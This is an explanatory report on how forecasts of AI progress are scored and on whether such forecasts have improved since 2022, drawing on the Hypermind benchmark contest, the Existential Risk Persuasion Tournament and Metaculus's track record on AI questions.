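# Have forecasts of AI progress become more accurate since 2022?

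## How is a forecast about AI scored, and how can its error change direction?

AI forecasting means making dated predictions about artificial intelligence that someone can later check. A forecaster might predict the best system's score on a given test by a given day, or the year an AI system will first perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this report, an "AI forecast" is a forecast about AI, not one made by an AI system. Forecasters include researchers answering surveys, participants in forecasting tournaments, expert panels, writers of published scenarios, and users of Metaculus, an online platform that combines probabilities posted by thousands of people.

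Enough AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to settle some arguments. On several prominent measures, forecasters in 2022 expected less progress than occurred. They may since have learned from this and become more accurate, or they may have overcorrected and now expect too much. Distinguishing these possibilities takes some arithmetic, most of it simple.

### What makes a question checkable

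A prediction that AI "might soon transform medicine" cannot be proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can also say that the event almost happened, or that it is just late. The excuse about timing matters a good deal for AI because so many AI predictions are about dates. Tournaments prevent this vagueness and these excuses by making everyone answer the same questions with numbers.

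A question counts as resolved once rules that its writers fixed in advance yield an answer. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to define their terms, cover edge cases, and name a source that will still exist at resolution, with a fallback in case it does not. It strongly discourages changes once forecasting has opened. It also recommends a "Clairvoyance Test", which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the event happened. A question about whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply may not pass. A clairvoyant could watch everything the system ever does and still not know, because nobody has said how to tell such a goal from one the creators did supply. A question about whether any system will score 90% on a named benchmark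 (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) by a named date passes easily but is less interesting.

Bets can be worded unclearly even when money is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the matter went to an arbiter.

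### Why the date of the forecast decides

Earlier forecasts are those that people made by 31 December 2022, and later forecasts are those they made after it, regardless of when the questions resolved. For example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and some were superforecasters, meaning people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, usually on world affairs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the questions, which had resolved by mid-2025. Sorting by resolution date would put some of these answers under 2025 and treat them as evidence of how well people forecast now, even though every participant wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Any single dividing day is a little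 arbitrary, but with this one, everyone who made a later forecast could have tried a capable chatbot first.

Sorting Metaculus forecasts by date takes more care because users can revise them for as long as a question stays open. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each prediction counts in proportion to the time it stood, so a question open from 2021 to 2024 produces one score that covers both periods. Metaculus' "spot" score separates the periods more cleanly because it uses only the prediction standing at a chosen moment. Sorting by date does not by itself make the two groups comparable, because they can differ in horizon (the time between a forecast and its resolution) and because questions such as "Will X happen before 2030?" can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end.

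### Scores for probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it does not (0.7²). Lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, and Metaculus calculates that picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

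Scoring conventions vary, which makes published numbers harder to compare. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) sum the squared gap over both outcomes, which doubles it, and put a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), both orientations are in use, but in most recent work lower scores are better.

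The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster's score were instead the probability she had given to whatever happened. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die and the question "will it land on six?" Forecasting the true probability, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average. Forecasting 5% raises the average to 0.80, so this rule rewards exaggeration. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating her real belief. The Brier score, the log score and the continuous ranked probability score are all proper.

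The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under the log score, a forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not, and scores nearer to zero are better. The log score and the Brier score mostly agree, but they differ on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen gets a log score of −4.6, and at 99.9% she gets −6.9. Her Brier score barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998. If she gave it 100%, her log score would be minus infinity, which is one reason to avoid probabilities very close to 0% or 100%. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% or above 99.9%. If many people gave tiny probabilities to AI achievements that then occurred, the choice of score affects how inaccurate they appear.

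Many AI questions ask for a number or a date, and the forecaster answers with a whole distribution: so much probability on a score below 50, so much on 50 to 60, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, handles these. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of x or less, and let y be the actual result:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the result is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the result be x or lower?" over all thresholds x. If a forecaster splits her probability evenly between 60 and 80 and the result is 90, her CRPS is 0.5² × 20 + 1² × 10 = 15 points. If she had forecast only the midpoint, 70, she would have scored 20, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the distance between the forecast and the result.

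The CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the actual result. The log score depends only on the probability given to the result itself, so two forecasters can get the same log score even if one of them put the rest of her probability on absurd outcomes. *Scoring Rules* illustrates this difference with goals in a football match.

None of these scores allows for difficulty. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the odds will average 0.25 on coin flips and 0.09 on events that have a 90% chance. This is why Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of questions. A partial remedy is to measure against a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues":

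Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

With a Brier score of 0.15 against a baseline's 0.20, skill is 0.25. A negative number means that the simple rule did better.

### Calibration and intervals

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. A single question can't test this, and small samples test it poorly. If 20 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the expected count is 14, with a standard deviation of about 2. A count of 12 would not be surprising, though it is also the expected count if each event has a 60% chance.

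Calibration can show the direction of a forecaster's error. If a forecaster gives many AI achievements a 30% chance each and half of them happen, the probabilities were too low and the forecaster underpredicted progress.

For numerical questions, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of results that fall inside the forecaster's intervals. An 80% interval normally runs from her 10th percentile to her 90th, so over many questions about eight results in ten should fall inside, one below and one above. If only five in ten benchmark scores fall inside, she was overconfident. If the other five all fall above, her forecasts were also too low.

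Anyone can achieve good coverage with wide enough intervals, so coverage alone is not enough to judge a forecast. In a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery, three methods for producing 95% intervals each captured close to 95% of the results, but their average widths ranged from 3.79 to 5.45. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score therefore penalizes width as well as misses. In the version where lower is better, the score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If the result is 75, an interval of 50 to 70 scores 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, while a wider interval of 40 to 80 scores 40. If the result is 65, both intervals contain it, and the narrower one does better, with a score of 20 against 40.

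### Size and direction

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. If the forecast for a benchmark score is 60 and the actual score is 80, the signed error is −20 and the absolute error is 20. Underprediction means expecting less progress than occurred, and overprediction means expecting more. For scores, a negative error is an underprediction. For dates, a positive error is an underprediction, so if someone expected a milestone in 2030 and it was reached in 2025, the error is +5 years. The same is true for costs, because progress makes them fall.

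A set of forecasts can have a small mean error but a large mean absolute error. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, works through ten days of temperature forecasts. Their mean error is only 0.8 °C because forecasts that were too warm partly cancelled those that were too cold, but their mean absolute error is 2.8 °C. Even terrible forecasts can have a mean error of zero, and the mean absolute error doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so a fair account needs both.

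The Brier score also hides the direction of an error. A 20% forecast for an AI achievement that happens scores 0.64, and so does an 80% forecast for one that does not. The average of p − o shows the direction, provided that "yes" always means more progress. *Forecast verification using information and noise*, a paper from weather forecasting, similarly criticizes standard scores for mixing bias with forecast uncertainty.

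Squared errors have one convenience here. Robeson and Willmott (2023) argue that the mean absolute error is the easier average to interpret, but part of the historical preference for squares comes from how readily they split into parts:

Mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

This holds because each error equals the mean error plus a deviation from it. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero, leaving the squared bias plus the variance. In the temperature example, the mean squared error is 10, of which 0.8² = 0.64 comes from bias and 9.36 from variance.

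In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that this equation is "completely trivial" and also extremely important, because scatter counts toward error in the same way as bias. He was interested in scatter between people who judge the same case, but the variance in a forecasting record can also be scatter across one person's answers.

### Four invented forecasters

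Suppose four forecasters answer the same five questions, each about the best AI score, out of 100, on some benchmark at the end of a year. Una is always 20 points too low, and Otto is always 20 points too high. Mira is always off by 20 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Clara is always off by 5.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Variance | Mean squared error |
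|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 40 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 75 | | | | |
| Una | 20 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 55 | −20 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Otto | 60 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 95 | +20 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Mira | 60 | 35 | 80 | 50 | 95 | +4 | 20 | 384 | 400 |
| Clara | 35 | 60 | 55 | 75 | 70 | −1 | 5 | 24 | 25 |

Una represents the earlier forecasts, and each of the other forecasters represents what the later ones might look like. If the later forecasts resemble Otto's, the error has only changed sign and forecasting has not improved. Someone could still truthfully report that forecasters have stopped underestimating AI, and readers might well take that as improvement. Pooling Una's record with Otto's would be even more misleading, because their combined mean error is exactly zero. If the later forecasts resemble Mira's, the bias has almost gone but accuracy is no better. Forecasting has improved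 only if the later forecasts resemble Clara's.

The identity also shows what kind of correction would help. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a team of shooters whose shots all miss the target in the same place, so the next shot is easy to predict. Una's errors are similarly predictable. Adding 20 points to all her forecasts would make them perfect, and adding 40 would give her Otto's errors. For Mira, the best constant adjustment is to subtract 4 points, which would lower her mean squared error only from 400 to 384.

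Mira's pattern occurs in practice. The tournament participants who in 2022 underestimated future AI progress also overestimated progress in climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Averaging their errors over both subjects would have made them look less biased than they were on either. The same could happen within AI if forecasters overestimated progress on one kind of question and underestimated it on another.

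An error can also change direction when the forecast stays the same. A forecaster who always expects a benchmark score to rise by 30 points in a year is 20 points too low when it rises by 50, and 20 points too high when it rises by 10. A shift from too low to too high after 2022 could therefore come from forecasts of larger gains or from slower progress. To tell which, we need to look at the forecasts and the outcomes as well as the difference between them. One way to compare them is the gain ratio, which is the improvement a forecast implied divided by the improvement that occurred.

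The later forecasts may be more accurate, with smaller absolute errors or lower Brier and CRPS scores on comparable questions. Their errors may instead be as large as before but in the opposite direction, or as large as before but now mixed in direction. Forecasters may also still underestimate progress by about the same margin. Errors can shrink and change direction at the same time, for example by moving from 20 points too low to 5 points too high.

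## How far did the forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022 miss?

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast progress on four AI benchmarks. He recruited the contestants through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their forecasts are. For each benchmark, contestants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

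Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and a system has to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognizes what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well it classifies images altered to fool it.

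Steinhardt's research group had built MATH, and at least one person told the group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI models could do. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%.

### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | −10.4 |
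| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | −2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 66.6 | +3.8 |

The mean absolute error across the four benchmarks was 13.5 points, and MATH accounts for about 70% of it. The average miss on the other three was 5.5 points. The forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 5.8 points, but they rose by 43.4, a gain ratio of 0.13. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, so even in this contest not every error was an underestimate.

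The distributions were also too narrow. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would have two or more results fall outside its 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

The size of the MATH error is partly due to timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Until then the record was about 7%. If Steinhardt had chosen 29 June instead, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high, and the contest's worst underprediction would have been a modest overprediction. The forecasters deserve no credit for this, since they had given almost no probability to anything like Minerva appearing that summer.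 But because progress on a single benchmark can come in jumps, the sign of the error on a single date is weak evidence about how fast people expected AI to improve.

The forecasts for later years do not depend on a single day. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected scores on MATH of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early. Steinhardt had found that forecast startlingly high, and wrote that it made him expect faster progress than before.

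Low pay and restrictive software may have made the contest's forecasts worse, but better-paid forecasters using software without the restriction were also surprised by progress on MATH. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, later put a 40% chance on this limit having kept the MMLU result out of his 90% interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. They used different software, without the limit, and gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by then.

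### New forecasts after Minerva

Steinhardt reviewed the first results in July 2022 and guessed that the median AI researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He based this on his earlier surprise at the forecasts, his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some conversations, but had no recorded predictions to check it against. He challenged researchers to register forecasts for the coming year, and on 17 July 2022 he published his own.

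A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared three sets of forecasts for 30 June 2023: his own, the Metaculus community's from the same day, and Hypermind's, which closed on 14 August 2022. The best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the best MMLU score to 86.4%, from GPT-4 itself. Neither result surprised Steinhardt. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and somewhat too little on MMLU. The Metaculus forecasts were similar but a little higher, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

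Hypermind's MATH distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, so he rated it higher than his own. Its MMLU distribution missed badly and was again too low. In July 2022, its median MMLU forecast for the following summer was only 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the techniques of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, ought to give 74.2%.

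The reason is still unsettled. A participant who commented on the review suspected that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that its display of current scores lowered uninformed forecasts. The commenter also asked whether some of the forecasts were a year old and had never been updated. The commenter had declined to forecast MMLU because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

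The revised forecasts did better overall. The cleanest comparison is for MATH on Hypermind, where the target date stayed the same. The August 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21%, about 49 points too low. By August 2022, the platform's distribution for that date included the result. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the horizon was shorter and forecasters had seen Minerva. There was also less progress left to miss, since the best score rose by 43 points in the first year and 19 in the second. A forecaster who predicted "no change" each summer would have cut their error by more than half without becoming any better at forecasting.

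*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the 2023 results as another underestimate. That is true of Hypermind's MMLU forecast but not of the whole set, because the paper's own figures put the MATH result at the 41st percentile, which means the forecast was slightly too high. The direction of the MATH error also depended on the question's rules. The researchers who set the MATH record had found a better way to pick the right answer from many attempts, which added about 10 points but did not count because they had trained it on data that the question excluded. With those points, the 2023 score would have been about 80%, close to what Steinhardt expected for 2024, and he would have underpredicted on both benchmarks.

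His written reasoning is somewhat better evidence of skill than two percentiles are. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH in advance, and thought it was easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. Afterwards, he attributed roughly 8 points of the gain of about 18 to training the model on step-by-step solutions, 5 to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between the model's size and its training data, and 2 to more data. He subtracted 1 because the new model had less math-specific training than Minerva. Most of these factors were on his list, but he had forgotten that the amount of data would grow along with the models, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects.

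*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these contests that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is weak, because Steinhardt relied on what researchers had told him in hallways for the first year and on formal forecasts, some with a little money attached, for the second. He suspected that much of the difference came from the extra effort put into the formal forecasts, and from researchers who volunteer a forecast probably being better at it than those who don't.

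All these revised forecasts date from July and August 2022, so they belong with the earlier forecasts. At least some people had corrected their expectations for these two benchmarks before ChatGPT was released.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's much larger tournament began in June 2022 and overlapped with this correction. About half its participants were superforecasters and half were experts, though published accounts conflict over which group had 80 members and which had 89. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, with horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The institute counts 172 questions. Other accounts give 59, probably because they count a question about several dates only once.

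The organizers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about catastrophic risks could persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first submitted forecasts on their own, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and forecasting.

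Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Accuracy is hard to reward when a question won't resolve for decades, so for those questions the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can't show whether the whole group is wrong.

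Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides debated extensively, but after four months neither had materially changed the other's views.

Of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, three asked for scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. A fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

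| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages, 24.6% and 9.7%, look worse than they are, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% over many questions, not 100%. This assumes that each figure is the probability the group gave to a result at least as good as the real one, in which case a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

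Four questions is a small sample, but the superforecasters' result is hard to explain by bad luck. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25 tries, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000. The questions are not really independent, since one better language model can raise several scores together, so both results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than these odds suggest. The experts' result could plausibly come from a mild bias and some bad luck. However, all eight figures in the table are below 50%, so neither group overpredicted progress on any of the four questions.

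Minerva appeared during the tournament and affected the MATH forecasts. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' first-round forecast gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Minerva came within five points of that score just as the first round was ending. The experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because more of them had heard of Minerva in time.

By the final round, the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts a good deal, and the experts' median for 2024 was 80%. Both groups' forecasts were still too low, even though some participants knew about the Hypermind contest and one cited its first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

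The experts gave a 21.4% chance to the MATH result, which puts it above their median of 80%. Since no score can exceed 100%, their median was at most 20 points too low. The 2021 Hypermind forecast for MATH in 2024 was 31%, at least 49 points too low. Most of the error on this benchmark had therefore disappeared by October 2022, although the experts' median was still too low.

In August 2023 Steinhardt tried to judge the tournament early by using the current Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of results. Metaculus gave about a 25% chance that MATH scores would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentiles were 15% and 30%. He concluded that the experts looked better, though overconfident at the top of their range, and that the superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low throughout their range. The resolved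 questions support his ranking. The superforecasters did slightly better than the Metaculus forecasts implied, since the probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2% suggest that the actual scores were just below their 95th percentiles.

The superforecasters also seem to have expected too little spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives forecasts of how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, may have cost around $60 million, although estimates vary a lot. If that is about right, spending had passed the superforecasters' figure more than a year and a half before the deadline. For 2030, the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters went up only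 a little. Debate can evidently pull the better-informed side toward the other, but we won't know until 2030 whether it made the experts' forecast less accurate.

*Language models surprised us*, an essay on these contests, concludes that language models surprised most people in 2022 and 2023, including researchers and superforecasters. The tournament supports this for superforecasters and, more weakly, for experts. The essay's conclusion fits less well with the July 2022 forecasts by Steinhardt and Metaculus, which were close to the results a year later. Forecasters in the second half of 2022 therefore differed a good deal in how much later progress would surprise them.

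### Why the two groups tied overall

Over all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, although the superforecasters did much worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that only a small share of the questions were about AI. The rest concerned renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The superforecasters generally expected less technological change than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Both groups were too optimistic about the price of renewable hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the superforecasters came closer on both. Their median forecast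 for carbon dioxide removal in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year, compared with the experts' 0.60 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million.

This makes it harder to say that the superforecasters were bad at forecasting technology or that the experts were good at it. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or they may have been as optimistic about their field as the climate experts were about theirs, and luckier because AI advanced quickly. Four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

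The median participant still outscored a comparison group of educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations, which would put the group at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters did no better than either of two simple rules: assuming no change or extrapolating the current trend. According to the institute, this is because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly and kept to their trend.

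When events are rare, the "no change" rule can beat an accurate forecaster. Suppose that a tournament has ten questions, each about a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening in the period. The rule gives every disaster a probability of zero. In about 82% of such tournaments, no disaster occurs and the rule gets a perfect score, narrowly beating a forecaster who correctly says 2% each time. The forecaster would score better over enough tournaments, but 38 questions over three years are not enough.

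Individual forecasts also vary from person to person, and taking the median removes much of that variation. The median was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat a forecast that extended the existing trend. A median can't remove an error that most people share, and on the AI questions both groups erred in the same direction.

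The institute's summary gives the comparison with these rules only for all subjects combined, so it does not show that "no change" beat people at forecasting AI. On MATH, the best score during the final round was about 50% and the result was above 80%, so "no change" missed by about 30 points more than the experts' median did. For Olympiad gold, a rule that expects no change assigns zero probability to what happened.

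The trend rule is harder to judge, because someone has to choose which stretch of the past to extrapolate. The record on MATH had hardly moved in the year before Minerva, so a trend drawn on 29 June 2022 would have predicted a score near 7% for 2024. A straight line drawn a day later, from 6.9% in August 2021 to Minerva's 50.3%, would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. A forecaster would have needed some judgment to get a sensible answer from either, so anyone who recommends forecasting AI from trends has to say how to choose them.

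More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly an AI with human-level ability in all areas. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The questions resolved so far are little help in judging which group is right about the larger risks, because participants' accuracy on them has almost no correlation with how dangerous they think the rest of the century will be.

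## What does Metaculus's record on AI questions show?

The two tournaments of 2021 and 2022 scored only a few AI questions, mostly about language-model benchmarks that improved unusually fast. Metaculus has a much larger record, with 152 AI questions resolved by May 2023 on subjects ranging from image recognition to the price of graphics chips. On these questions, forecasters before 2023 expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much in most other areas.

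### Two ways of combining forecasts

Metaculus displays a community prediction, which on a yes-or-no question is the median of users' current probabilities, with more weight on recent ones. Using a median limits how far one extreme forecast can move the result. In an example from Metaculus, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%, while the average would be 53%. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones.

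Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, say that the community prediction on numeric questions averages users' whole probability distributions. If half the users expect a score near 60 and half expect one near 80, the combined forecast has peaks near 60 and 80 and little probability at 70.

Metaculus used to produce a second forecast, the "Metaculus prediction", which it retired in November 2024. This forecast gave more weight to users with better records, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100% to offset systematic biases in human judgment. For questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021, it was about as accurate as the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 compared with 0.108. The gap was wider on AI questions, so it matters which of the two forecasts an analysis scored.

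### Weak evidence of overprediction in 2021

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, examined 64 resolved AI questions in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021). He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. He found weak evidence that forecasters expected more AI progress than occurred, the opposite of the error on the MATH benchmark.

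The evidence comes mainly from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but 11 did, so the probabilities were on average 16 percentage points too high. If the probabilities were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer developments would happen only about 2.5% of the time, though the questions probably weren't independent. Users who gave lower probabilities did better. The 25th percentile of users' probabilities implied 13.7 developments, and with those probabilities 11 or fewer would happen about a quarter of the time.

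This tilt did not show up in the Brier score. The community scored 0.2027, and Dillon calculated an expected score of 0.2032 if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated. All these questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so forecasters who expected too much on them could still expect too little over five years.

Across the 16 numeric questions, forecasters did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress, which was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. But they were far too confident. Only two results fell between the forecasts' 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have two or fewer results in that range about once in 500 tries.

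Questions that asked for a date are harder to interpret. Six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than forecast, but this is weak evidence of underprediction because the late ones were still open. Dillon therefore checked how many of all 41 date questions the community had expected to resolve by then. It had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance. Even at the lowest probabilities consistent with his groupings, the expected number of resolutions among those 11 was 5.75, and four had resolved. One more perhaps should have been marked as resolved, according to comments on the question, which would remove most of the gap. Of the remaining 30, each with a chance below 25%, three had resolved.

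Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. On one task, nobody seemed to have tried to beat the record. On another question, a result met the technical requirements, but its creators had not submitted it to a journal, which the question also required. A forecast about graphics chips failed because demand from bitcoin miners pushed up their price.

### Were the forecasts "near chance"?

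In March 2023, Metaculus' track-record page showed a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction in the category "artificial intelligence", compared with 0.126 for all questions on the site. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so one analyst described the AI forecasts as close to random. The community's score a year before resolution was worse, at 0.254, though it was based on only 13 questions.

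Metaculus replied in May that this category contained only a small part of its AI questions. Its own analysis combined several AI categories and covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 numeric ones. It scored the numeric questions with the CRPS, after rescaling each question's range to run from 0 to 1. The baselines were 50% on every yes-or-no question and an even spread of probability across the range of every numeric one.

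| | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Numeric questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

Lower is better in both rows. Relative to these baselines, the community's skill was 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on numeric ones.

Metaculus objected to "near chance" mainly because a score near 0.25 can come from hard questions as well as from ignorance. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin flips. A forecaster who states an event's true probability p scores p(1 − p) on average, which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 29% and 71%.

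Metaculus then simulated its 64 questions on the assumption that the community's probabilities were exactly right. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the community scored worse than its actual 0.207. That score was therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and Metaculus argued that nobody could call such forecasts "near chance".

This last step doesn't follow, because forecasts can be calibrated but uninformative. Someone who answers 50% on 64 questions, half of which resolve "yes", is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likely developments from the unlikely ones. To show that its forecasts contained information, Metaculus needs to compare them with an uninformed person's guesses, and 50% is a weak guess because most questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" resolve "no". In Dillon's set, 27% of the developments happened. Giving every question a 27% chance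 would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.2027. In the category that started the dispute, about 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes", and giving each of them that chance would have scored 0.232, also slightly better than the community. The comparison is a little harsh, since nobody could have known these exact rates in advance. But a rough guess that most such questions resolve "no" requires no knowledge of AI, and it would have done about as well as the community on both sets.

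The Metaculus prediction did much better on this test, scoring 0.168 in the same category, well ahead of 0.232. Metaculus suspected that AI scores were worse than the site's average because AI questions are intrinsically harder. This is plausible, since a site-wide average includes many questions with nearly certain answers. But difficulty can't explain the gap between the community prediction's 0.237 and the Metaculus prediction's 0.168, because both forecasts covered the same category. The users with better records, or the adjustment toward the extremes, could remove some of the uncertainty in the community's AI forecasts.

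On numeric questions, by contrast, the simpler community prediction did slightly better. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst numeric AI questions, and that moving its forecasts toward the extremes increased that overconfidence. Dillon likewise found that too few numeric results fell inside the forecasters' intervals.

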